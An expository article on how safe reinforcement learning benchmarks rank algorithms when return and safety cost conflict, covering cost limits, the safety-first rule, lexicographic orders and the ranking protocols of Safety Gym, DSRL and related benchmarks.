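# Ranking safe reinforcement learning algorithms when safety and return conflict

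## Return, cost and the cost limit in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number that grades each result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm. Researchers train robots, mostly simulated ones, to do a job well while keeping harm under a limit, and they compare training methods on both numbers. The method that does the job best often causes more harm than the others, so ranking the methods requires a rule for ordering them by both numbers.

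### Policies, episodes and the constrained problem

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of a tutorial, sets out the basic vocabulary of ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent, such as a robot's controller, repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Starting states vary and many policies choose actions partly at random, so the same policy might earn 12 in one episode and 19 in the next. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. From here on, "return" means this average.

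Safe reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a cost at every step, which is zero when nothing bad happens. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, and the average total is the policy's cost. Researchers have proposed many ways of stating a safety requirement. The most widely adopted one, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark built for fast simulation, is a ceiling on this average total. The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit, d. For a policy π and episodes of n steps, the problem is:

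> maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d
>
> R(π) = average over episodes of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)
>
> C(π) = average over episodes of (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step. A policy with C(π) ≤ d is safe. Papers that draw on optimization call such a policy "feasible", as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost function and limit.

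An alternative to a cost limit is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object that nobody can work out before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. They also argue that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A cost limit expresses that point directly. Somebody still has to write the cost function and choose the limit d, though, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that mistakes there could also produce unsafe agents.

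The limit applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 240 in the tenth averages 24, so it is safe under a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a bound on the probability of a high total cost, but their own experiments use the plain average.

The meaning of the cost limit d also depends on whether costs are discounted. Textbook definitions often discount rewards and costs by multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less and infinite sums stay finite. A robot that incurs 25 units of cost spread evenly over 1,000 steps has an undiscounted cost of 25, but a discounted cost of about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum, and that the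 limit and the cost must be on the same scale. Tomilin and colleagues define the problem with discounting but report undiscounted totals, as is common. Return and cost are undiscounted here unless the text says otherwise.

### A robot among hazards

Safety Gym's Goal task illustrates these ideas. In its simplest version, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards moves around a flat floor to reach a goal circle. Each time it reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Other circles mark hazards that the robot can drive through, and the quickest route to the goal often crosses them.

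According to *Goal*, a documentation page for Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the robot receives a small reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, loses some for moving away, and receives a bonus for each goal it reaches. The cost is 1 for every time step in which the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The first difficulty level with hazards has eight of them and one vase, which the robot can knock into without adding to the cost. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

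Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25. With one unit of cost per unsafe step and 1,000 steps, the robot may spend an average of up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The simulator doesn't require this limit, which they describe as the human designer's choice, but 25 has become a convention, and Lim and Yoo still used it in November 2026. Tomilin and colleagues tested one safe algorithm with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return far more than raising it to 35 increased it.

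Safe behaviour sometimes reduces return very little on a task like this. Tomilin and colleagues drew the paths of two trained robots through a single episode of their own version of Goal. The robot trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The robot trained with CRPO, a safe algorithm, steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31. One episode can't establish averages, and the gap is often much wider on harder tasks, but the example shows the kind of behaviour that return and cost measure.

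### Seeds, evaluation episodes and normalized scores

Researchers estimate R(π) and C(π) by running the trained policy for a number of episodes and averaging the results. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 episodes. Averaging accounts for chance variation between one policy's episodes, but training also involves chance. An algorithm starts from random network weights and explores partly at random, so two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce quite different policies. Each independent run, with its own random numbers, is called a seed, and published figures are usually averages over seeds.

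Studies differ in how many seeds they run. Ray and colleagues ran three, Lim and Yoo eight, and Tomilin and colleagues ten. To measure the effect of using fewer seeds, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, then computed the 95% confidence interval around the average final score for smaller numbers of seeds. The interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Small samples can also make results look more precise than they are. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

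Comparing or averaging scores from different tasks requires a common scale. In Lim and Yoo's experiments on Goal, good policies earn a return of about 20. On one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, in which a humanoid robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, a safe algorithm earns 4,988. The Goal score would barely affect an average of the two. The usual remedy is to normalize each score by dividing it by a reference value for its task.

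Return is typically divided by PPO's return on the same task, so 1.0 means "as good as an algorithm that ignores safety". There are at least two conventions for cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, divide cost by the limit, so anything above 1.0 is unsafe. Ray and colleagues divide the amount by which cost exceeds the limit (zero for a safe policy) by the same amount for PPO. If the limit is 25 and PPO's cost is 60, a cost of 27 becomes 1.08 under the first convention and 2/35, or about 0.06, under the second. Only the first convention distinguishes between safe policies with different costs. With the same limit, it converts costs of 5 and 24 to 0.2 and 0.96, while the second converts both to 0.

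A normalized score is misleading when its reference is poor. Ji and colleagues report a normalized return of 5.30 for one safe algorithm on a task where the robot has to push a box. The score is probably this high because PPO, the reference, learned the task badly, not because the safe algorithm pushed boxes five times as well as is possible without safety rules.

### Four policies on one task

Suppose that four policies have been through the same evaluation on a Goal-like task with d = 25. The numbers are invented.

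| Policy | Return | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 15 | 24 | 0 |
| Fast | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Reckless | 20 | 60 | 35 |

Idle stands still, Careful stays just within the limit, and Fast exceeds it by two time steps per episode. Reckless moves carelessly through hazards and still gets a lower return than Fast.

Real results are similar to this example. On the Goal task, Lim and Yoo trained a well-known safe algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), in several ways. One version had a return of 21.23 and a cost of 27.02. When they added a safety margin to the limit during training, return fell to 18.83 and cost to 21.19. A version that used outdated estimates of its own cost had a return of 15.13 and a cost of 55.48. These three versions resemble Fast, Careful and Reckless, although the gap in return between the first two is smaller than in the example.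 When Ji and colleagues tested safe algorithms on the Goal task with a four-legged robot, two of them resembled Idle, with a normalized return and a normalized cost of 0.00.

Ranking the four policies by return alone gives the order Fast, Reckless, Careful, Idle. This is a poor result for a safety benchmark, because Reckless has the highest cost and still ranks above a policy that stays within the cost limit. Ranking by cost alone gives Idle, Careful, Fast, Reckless, which puts a robot that does nothing in first place.

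Dominance is one way to use return and cost together without favouring either. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses this definition for trucks, with safety, time and energy as the objectives. Fast dominates Reckless because it has a higher return (25 against 20) and a lower cost (27 against 60), so someone who cares only about return and cost has no reason to prefer Reckless.

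That is the only one of the six pairs it settles. In the other five, the policy with more return also has more cost. Idle, Careful and Fast are therefore all incomparable with one another, and Reckless is incomparable with Careful. Even Idle and Reckless are incomparable, though their costs are 0 and 60, because Reckless has more return.

None of these comparisons uses the cost limit. Replacing cost with violation would include it. Careful then dominates Idle, because both have zero violation and Careful has a higher return. But this replacement assumes that 24 time steps in a hazard are no worse than none. Ray and colleagues' argument about saturation supports that assumption, while someone who thinks that every contact does some damage will reject it. Both measures leave the comparison between Careful and Fast undecided, and that comparison matters most in practice.

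Any complete ranking therefore needs a further rule, and that rule is a value judgement. If a time step of unsafe contact stands for scraped paint, three more of them seem worth accepting for ten points of return, and Fast should win. If it stands for a wheel on somebody's foot, Idle may be the only acceptable policy of the four, even though the table is the same. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) says more generally that what the user values "may drastically alter the desired solution", and recommends finding that out before choosing a method. Benchmarks rarely have a particular user to ask. A common choice is the safety-first rule, which ranks every safe policy above every unsafe one and so puts Careful first. Ray and colleagues use a version of this rule, but they also write that "different comparison rules will be appropriate for different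 situations".

### One task and many tasks

The rankings so far have compared policies on a single task. Benchmarks are meant to rank algorithms, and an algorithm produces a different policy on every task. Ordering policies on one task and combining the orders from many tasks are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

Ji and colleagues' results for two algorithms, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, show why. At each update, CPO works out anew how to stay within the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps a running penalty on cost and adjusts it during training. The table gives their normalized return, followed by their normalized cost, on three versions of the Goal task that differ only in the robot.

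| Robot | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Point (simple, drives and turns) | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 1.09 |
| Doggo (four legs) | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.69 |

With the point robot, neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, as with Fast and Careful, so their order depends on the rule. With the car, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates because it has more return and less cost. With the four-legged robot, CPO dominates. Any sensible rule for a single task will respect dominance, so it will rank TRPO-Lagrangian first with the car and CPO first with the four-legged robot. To say which algorithm is better overall, one has to decide how much a win with the car counts against a win with the four-legged robot, and whether the size of the win matters.

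## The safety-first rule and other lexicographic orders

A lexicographic order ranks lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, and second letters matter only when the first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the usual definition: compare the entries from first to last, and the first entry that differs determines the order. For policies on a single task, the first entry measures safety and the second is return. The ranking then depends heavily on whether the first entry is the cost itself or only the violation, which is the cost's excess over the limit.

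### The three clauses

The safety-first rule uses the violation. A safe policy beats an unsafe one, the higher return wins between two safe policies, and the smaller violation wins between two unsafe ones. In symbols:

> v(π) = max(0, C(π) − d)
>
> π beats π′ if
>
> (1) v(π) = 0 and v(π′) > 0, or
>
> (2) v(π) = v(π′) = 0 and R(π) > R(π′), or
>
> (3) 0 < v(π) < v(π′)

With d = 25, the safety-first rule ranks the four invented policies in the order Careful, Idle, Fast, Reckless. Careful and Idle are safe, so they take the top two places, and Careful ranks first because its return is 15 and Idle's is 0. Fast ranks above Reckless because it exceeds the limit by 2, while Reckless exceeds it by 35. Fast has the highest return of the four, but it ranks below Idle, a robot that stands still, because the rule never compares Fast's return with another policy's.

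The rule comes from evolutionary optimization. Deb's *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (preprint 1998, published 2000) proposed it for searches that keep a population of candidate designs. Such a search repeatedly draws two designs at random, keeps the better one, and combines the survivors into new designs. It therefore needs a way to compare two designs when the one with the better objective value breaks a constraint. The usual method was to add a penalty to the objective, equal to the violation times some parameter. Deb tested this on the design of a welded beam. With a small parameter, 13 of 50 runs never found a feasible beam. With large parameters, every run found one, but the best beam was in most cases more than 50% worse than the true optimum. Ray and colleagues had the same complaint about penalties in reinforcement learning.

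Deb's three clauses need no such parameter because no comparison weighs the objective against the violation. He credits the criteria to a personal communication from the computer scientist David Goldberg in 1992, and notes that Powell and Skolnick published a method satisfying them in 1993, though theirs still used a penalty parameter. On a test problem where only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible, their method found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs with the parameter set to 1, while Deb's found one in every run. This is good evidence that the rule steers a search well, but it doesn't show whether the rule is also a good way to rank finished results. Optimization researchers soon used it for that too. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (Hellwig and Beyer, 2018) reports that the rule is also known as "superiority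 of feasible solutions" and that the field's main competitions commonly use it to rank algorithms' runs.

### Minimizing cost without a limit

The strict lexicographic order ranks policies by cost itself, lowest first, and uses return only to break exact ties. The order for the four policies is therefore Idle, Careful, Fast, Reckless, the same as ranking by cost alone, because no two of them have the same cost. Return would matter if a fifth policy reached one nearby goal without touching a hazard, for a return of 3 and a cost of 0. It would tie with Idle on cost and beat it on return, and it would beat Careful on cost.

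The two orders are close relatives. If violation replaces cost as the first entry, all safe policies tie on it and return decides between them. The link also runs through the limit. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so with a limit of zero the violation equals the cost. The strict lexicographic order is therefore the safety-first rule with d = 0, provided that return breaks ties between unsafe policies. Raising the limit moves the order step by step towards a ranking by return alone:

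| Cost limit d | Safe policies | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idle | Idle, Careful, Fast, Reckless |
| 25 | Idle, Careful | Careful, Idle, Fast, Reckless |
| 27 | Idle, Careful, Fast | Fast, Careful, Idle, Reckless |
| 60 | all four | Fast, Reckless, Careful, Idle |

*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) describes the ε-constrained method, which deliberately relaxes the limit by ε and compares candidates below the relaxed limit by their objective. At ε = 0, it becomes the lexicographic order, which compares candidates by violation and then by objective. With one constraint, setting ε = 2 has the same effect on the four policies as raising d to 27, and ranks Fast first.

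### Training objectives and evaluation rules

Lexicographic orders are also used as training objectives in reinforcement learning. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built algorithms that minimize cost first and then, among the policies that do so, maximize reward. One family predicts the future cost and reward of every available action, keeps the actions whose predicted cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Another family adjusts the policy directly. It reduces cost first, then raises reward while keeping cost within a tolerance of the level already reached.

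Neither family needs a cost limit. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to use them, because a designer may want a policy to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe the environment allows it to be. They also point out that this goal is "qualitatively different" from maximizing reward under a constraint and generally leads to a different policy. Among the four policies, a constrained learner would settle on Careful and a lexicographic learner on Idle.

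One result in their experiments resembled Idle. In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid towards a goal region, incurs a cost for entering unsafe squares, and is pushed in a random direction one time in ten. The lexicographic algorithm based on action values was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two of the policy-based lexicographic algorithms were as safe as several constrained algorithms and earned more reward than any of them. So a lexicographic objective doesn't always produce a policy that does nothing, at least with approximate learning and a tolerance.

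Skalse and colleagues plotted reward and cost separately and discussed the curves, rather than ranking the algorithms lexicographically. An experimenter can choose the rule for ranking trained policies independently of the objective used to train them. Under a strict lexicographic evaluation, the agent that received no reward in GridNav would have ranked first.

Ranking finished results by a lexicographic order is much easier than training an agent to follow one. In a thresholded lexicographic order, every option that clears a threshold on the first objective is then compared on the next. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets out the steps for choosing an action this way. If no action clears the threshold, the agent keeps those that score best on that objective. With a cost limit as the threshold, this is very nearly the safety-first rule, and applying it to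 a table of finished results takes a few comparisons. For learning, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) say in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier approaches to lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most methods that learn action values, does not apply.

An evaluation rule can still favour an algorithm that trains on the same rule. *On the Behaviour of Differential Evolution for Problems with Dynamic Linear Constraints* (Hasani-Shoreh, Ameca-Alducin and colleagues, 2019) compared three versions of one optimizer, which used penalties, Deb's rules and the ε-constrained method, on problems whose constraints shift over time. It ranked the versions by violation first and objective second, an ordering based on Deb's rules. On problems with several constraints, the version that searched with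 Deb's rules came first in every test. In most of these experiments the algorithms found no feasible solution, so the ranking depended on which had the smallest total violation, and that is what Deb's rules select for. The Deb's rules version ranked first even on a test function where its average error, the distance from the best known solution, was 351, against 232 for penalties and 172 for the ε-constrained method.

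### Choices that the rule leaves open

People who adopt the three clauses still have to settle several details, and different choices can produce different rankings.

*A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) states the clauses with strict inequalities, so two unsafe candidates with the same violation tie. Hellwig and Beyer's formula breaks that tie by the objective. Both versions also tie safe policies with the same return, even if their costs differ. Careful, with a return of 15 and a cost of 24, therefore ties with a policy that has the same return and a cost of 5, even though that policy dominates it. For the order to respect dominance fully, cost must be added as a last tie-breaker.

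Exact ties are rare between averages over many episodes, so a ranking may also treat small differences as ties. If it does this pair by pair, the ranking can become circular. Suppose that lower cost wins unless two costs are within 25 of each other, in which case higher return wins. Fast beats Careful on return because their costs differ by 3, and Careful beats Idle on return because their costs differ by 24. But Idle beats Fast on cost because their costs differ by 27, so none of the three is best. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in training by measuring the tolerance from the best value available, not between pairs.

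With several cost functions, the evaluator needs a single figure for the total violation. Summing the individual violations is popular, according to Hellwig and Beyer, but a plain sum depends on the units. Deb first normalizes the constraints, for example by dividing the stress in the beam by the maximum permitted stress. A different approach, in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), is to count the violated constraints first and use the amount of violation only to break ties. Here are three invented unsafe policies with a limit of 25 on time steps in hazards and a limit of 1,000 on total contact force:

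| Policy | Hazard steps | Contact force | Plain sum of violations | Sum after dividing by the limits | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.400 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 1,050 | 50 | 0.050 | 1 |
| C | 26 | 1,005 | 6 | 0.045 | 2 |

The plain sum gives the order C, A, B, and the normalized sum gives C, B, A. Ranking by the number of broken limits and breaking ties by the normalized sum gives B, A, C. This puts C last even though it has the smallest total violation.

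An evaluator might also leave unsafe policies unranked. Deb ordered infeasible designs by violation alone because this pulls the search towards the feasible region, and because nobody bothers to work out the price of a beam that cannot be built. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) ranks infeasible designs by scaled violation only to guide the search, and never recommends one. If the search ends without a feasible design, the method reports only that it found none.

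Neither of Deb's reasons fully applies to a benchmark. Ranking happens after the search has ended, and Fast, though unsafe, did run and reach its goals. An evaluator could still reasonably tie all unsafe policies for last place, but readers would then learn very little from hard tasks. In Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues' tests with several constraints, this would have removed most of the ranking.

### Writing the order as a single score

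A single score for each policy would be convenient, since it would turn ranking into sorting. For the three clauses without tie-breaking, such a score exists. The only difficulty is to keep every safe policy above every unsafe one however low its return, and a curve that squeezes all returns into the range between 0 and 1 takes care of that:

> S(π) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R(π))) if π is safe
>
> S(π) = −v(π) if π is unsafe

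A safe policy's score is above 0 and rises with return, while an unsafe policy's score is below 0 and falls as violation grows. The score ranks the four policies in the right order, with Careful at 0.9999997, Idle at 0.5, Fast at −2 and Reckless at −35. However, it drops abruptly at the limit. If Careful's cost rose while its return stayed at 15, its score would remain at 0.9999997 up to a cost of exactly 25, then drop to −0.01 at 25.01.

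Deb's own version, converted from minimizing to maximizing, scores a safe policy by its return and an unsafe policy by the lowest return of any safe policy in the comparison, minus the unsafe policy's violation. Careful then scores 15, Idle 0, Fast −2 and Reckless −35. If Idle drops out, the lowest safe return becomes 15, so Fast moves up to 13 and Reckless to −20. The remaining three stay in the same order, but the gap between Careful and Fast shrinks from 17 to 2. Only the order of these scores is meaningful, so averaging them over tasks would be a mistake.

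No such score exists for the strict lexicographic order if cost and return can take any value in a continuous range. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) gives a general form of the argument. The argument for cost and return is as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a score u, a single real number for each pair of cost and return, and that the better policy always has the higher score.
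2. For every possible cost c, imagine two policies with that cost, one with a return of 0 and one with a return of 1. The second is better, so its score is higher. The two scores mark the ends of an interval of positive length.
3. Now take a higher cost c′. Both policies with cost c beat both policies with cost c′, so the whole interval for c lies above the whole interval for c′. No two intervals overlap.
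4. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, and because the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one. There are therefore at least as many fractions as possible costs.
5. This is impossible. Fractions can be put in a numbered list, first, second, third and so on, while the real numbers in a continuous range cannot.

The argument rules out every scoring formula, not just weighted sums. It also applies to the safety-first rule once return breaks ties between unsafe policies, because the rule then ranks those policies in strict lexicographic order, first by violation and then by return. This holds even if such ties almost never occur.

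This problem does not arise for benchmark results because the measurements are not continuous. If each episode's cost is a whole number and the evaluator averages 128 episodes, two different average costs must differ by at least 1/128. As long as returns on the task span less than 100 points, the score R − 12,800 × C reproduces the strict lexicographic order exactly. A finer measurement of cost would require deducting more than 12,800 points of return per unit of cost.

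Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) show in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* that lexicographic learning problems can be reduced to a single reward. This is compatible with Debreu's result because the reduction doesn't preserve the full lexicographic order. It gives a value of minus infinity to every action outside the tolerance on a higher-priority task, so all the forbidden actions tie, and it gives the remaining actions their value on the lowest-priority task. That is enough for a learner, which needs only to find good actions. An evaluator who wants a complete strict order can keep two numbers. Mandler (2020) points out in *The lexicographic method in preference theory* that no single utility function represents a lexicographic preference over n quantities, but n utility functions, consulted in turn, represent it completely.

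## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks order their results

The safety-first rule orders any two policies unless they tie exactly. The published protocols of safe reinforcement learning benchmarks are less complete. Most rank safe results above unsafe ones, but they differ in how they compare two safe results, and several have no rule for comparing two unsafe ones.

### Comparing two training runs

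Ray and colleagues set out comparison rules for Safety Gym in 2019. They take three measurements from each training run: the return, the cost and the cost rate. The cost rate covers everything that happened during training:

> ρ = total cost over all of training / total number of training steps

They care about the cost rate because they expect robots to do more of their learning in the real world, where an accident early in training does as much harm as one at the end. A cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes had an average cost equal to the usual limit of 25.

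They call the choice of cost rate as a measure "potentially controversial". Its main attraction is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, even when two runs differ in length. They admit that a run whose cost swings up and down can have the same rate as a steady run, although the steady one is clearly preferable. The cost rate also counts cost below the limit, which fits poorly with their argument that safety has a saturation point.

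Two rules then compare the runs. Any agent that fails the constraint is strictly worse than any agent that meets it. Of two agents that meet it after the same amount of training, one is better if it dominates the other on return and cost rate.

Suppose that, among the four invented policies, Idle had a cost rate of 0.010 during training and Careful had 0.030. These rules rank Idle and Careful above Fast and Reckless, as the safety-first rule does, which orders four of the six pairs. But Careful no longer beats Idle, because Idle's cost rate is lower, so the two share the top rank. Fast and Reckless are also unordered because neither rule applies to two unsafe agents, which is odd because Fast dominates Reckless on return and cost.

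These gaps matter less for Ray and colleagues' purpose. They offer the rules as a guide to their discussion and define success on Safety Gym as improving both return and training cost while still ending with a safe policy. Dominance captures that kind of progress well, but it can't produce a complete ranking.

### Comparing algorithms by averaged scores

Safety Gym has 18 tasks with a constraint, made from three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. To compare algorithms across them, Ray and colleagues first normalize each run by the results of PPO on the same task:

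> normalized return = R / R(PPO)
>
> normalized violation = max(0, C − d) / max(0.000001, C(PPO) − d)
>
> normalized cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

The tiny number in the second formula prevents division by zero on tasks where PPO stays within the limit. On such a task, an algorithm that exceeded the limit by one unit would have a normalized violation of a million. This did not happen in the reported data, because PPO's normalized violation averages 1.0, which is only possible if PPO exceeded the limit on every task.

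They then average each measure over all tasks and seeds, and compare the averages much as they compare single runs. The average violation should be zero or "within noise of zero". Among the algorithms that pass this test, one dominates another if it does better on both average return and average cost rate. These are the averages over all 18 tasks, with three seeds per task. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), like PPO, ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds to PPO the same kind of penalty that TRPO-Lagrangian adds to TRPO.

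| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

No algorithm has an average violation of exactly zero, so on a strict reading all five fail and the rules order none of them. Ray and colleagues clearly intend a looser reading, because they write that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". If average violations of 0.026 and 0.018 count as zero, the two Lagrangian methods rank above PPO, TRPO and CPO, even though CPO earns more than twice the return of either. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. PPO, TRPO and CPO are all unsafe, so the rules do not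 rank them against each other. The looser reading therefore orders six of the ten pairs.

Ray and colleagues don't specify how much violation is "within noise", and their table of averages has no margins of error. A small positive average violation is also hard to avoid, because violation can never be negative. Suppose an algorithm has a cost of 20 with one seed and 30 with another. Its average cost is 25, which meets the limit, but its violations are 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If PPO's cost on the task is 60, its violation is 35, so the algorithm's normalized violation is 2.5/35, or about 0.07. That is well above the figure for either Lagrangian method.

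On this table, the safety-first rule would produce the same order for any threshold below 0.593. TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first, on return if both Lagrangian methods count as safe and on violation if neither does. The other Lagrangian method would rank second, followed by CPO, PPO and TRPO. The missing threshold is a problem for Safety Gym's rules mainly because they can't compare two unsafe algorithms.

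The choice of tasks also decides whether TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues report averages for several smaller sets:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian, return / cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian, return / cost rate | Does TRPO-Lagrangian dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 / 0.245 | 0.331 / 0.265 | No |
| Six-task selection | 0.380 / 0.323 | 0.565 / 0.322 | Yes |
| Point robot only | 0.348 / 0.278 | 0.565 / 0.274 | Yes |
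| Car robot only | 0.373 / 0.238 | 0.374 / 0.244 | No |
| Easier level only | 0.354 / 0.299 | 0.509 / 0.336 | No |
| Harder level only | 0.126 / 0.190 | 0.153 / 0.195 | No |

The six-task selection is recommended for researchers with limited computing power. Those who followed that advice would find that TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, but it does not dominate on all 18 tasks. The six-task finding depends on a difference of 0.001 in cost rate, which is very weak evidence with three seeds. Dominance ignores the size of differences, so this one counts as much as the gap of 0.185 in return.

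### Colour-marked tables

Cost during training loses its meaning when an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recordings. This is offline reinforcement learning, and the algorithm cannot cause an accident while it learns because it never acts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the main benchmark for it, DSRL, which covers 38 tasks. They evaluate the trained policy on return and cost alone, normalized as follows:

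> normalized return = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)
>
> normalized cost = (C + ε) / (d + ε)

The lowest and highest returns are constants for each task, taken from observed results, and ε is a small number that keeps the second formula defined when the limit is zero. Liu and colleagues list four criteria in order of importance: obeying the safety constraint, earning reward within it, coping with unfamiliar conditions, and resisting misleading data. Their main results cover the first two.

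Those results appear as a table with colours. Bold type marks a method whose normalized cost is below 1, grey marks an unsafe one, and blue marks the safe method with the highest return. Here is one of the 23 tasks in the table, in which the Point robot drives to goals, with the place that each method would take under the safety-first rule:

| Method | Return | Cost | Mark | Safety-first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
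| BCQ-Lag | 0.71 | 0.98 | Blue | 1 |
| BC-All | 0.65 | 0.95 | Bold | 2 |
| CPQ | 0.57 | 0.35 | Bold | 3 |
| BC-Safe | 0.43 | 0.54 | Bold | 4 |
| CDT | 0.69 | 1.12 | Grey | 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.74 | 1.18 | Grey | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.49 | 1.66 | Grey | 7 |

The colours mark BCQ-Lag as the winner and divide the other methods into safe and unsafe. They don't rank the three other safe methods or the three unsafe ones. A reader can rank these methods from the numbers, but only by using a rule that the benchmark doesn't specify.

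How a benchmark orders its results matters when a paper makes claims about methods that did not win. Liu and colleagues write that CDT, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, outperforms BC-Safe, which imitates the safe recordings, "in most tasks". By return alone, CDT is ahead on 22 of the 23 tasks. But CDT is safe on only 13 tasks and BC-Safe on 19, so under the safety-first rule the claim still holds, but only by 12 tasks to 11.

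Each entry in the table also averages results from three cost limits. A method with normalized costs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.45 would average 0.95 and appear in bold, even though it exceeded one of the three limits.

Ji and colleagues use nearly the same marks for Safety-Gymnasium, where algorithms learn by acting. Grey means that a method broke the limit, black that it complied, and green that it had the highest return within the limit. On one task, in which a model racing car has to press buttons, all nine algorithms broke the limit, with normalized costs from 1.19 to 13.73, so no entry is green. In DSRL, all seven methods also broke the limit on the harder button task for the Point robot, with normalized costs from 1.10 to 4.30. The safety-first rule would still rank these results by violation, but the colour coding gives a method 10% over the limit the same grey as one 330% over.

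### Near-ties for first place

Highlighting only the winner can exaggerate small differences. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the DSRL marks to avoid this. It uses blue for the safe method with the highest return and for any safe method whose return is within 0.05 of that. Measuring the tolerance from the highest safe return avoids circular rankings.

LexiSafe is an offline method that trains a policy first to reduce cost and then to raise return within the cost limit. Yang and colleagues compare it with five other offline methods on 12 tasks. In their table, LexiSafe has the highest safe return on nine tasks, counting ties, and on 11 when the band of 0.05 is applied. The band raises the count for LSPC-O, its closest competitor, from four tasks to seven, so the two methods look closer than they do under a strict count.

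However, a method that exceeds the cost limit by any amount counts as unsafe. On a task in which a simulated swimmer has to move forward without going too fast, LexiSafe and BC-Safe both have a return of 0.51, but LexiSafe's normalized cost is 0.92 and BC-Safe's is 1.07, just over the limit of 1. LexiSafe therefore gets the highest mark and BC-Safe gets none. If both were safe, the same difference in cost would not affect their marks.

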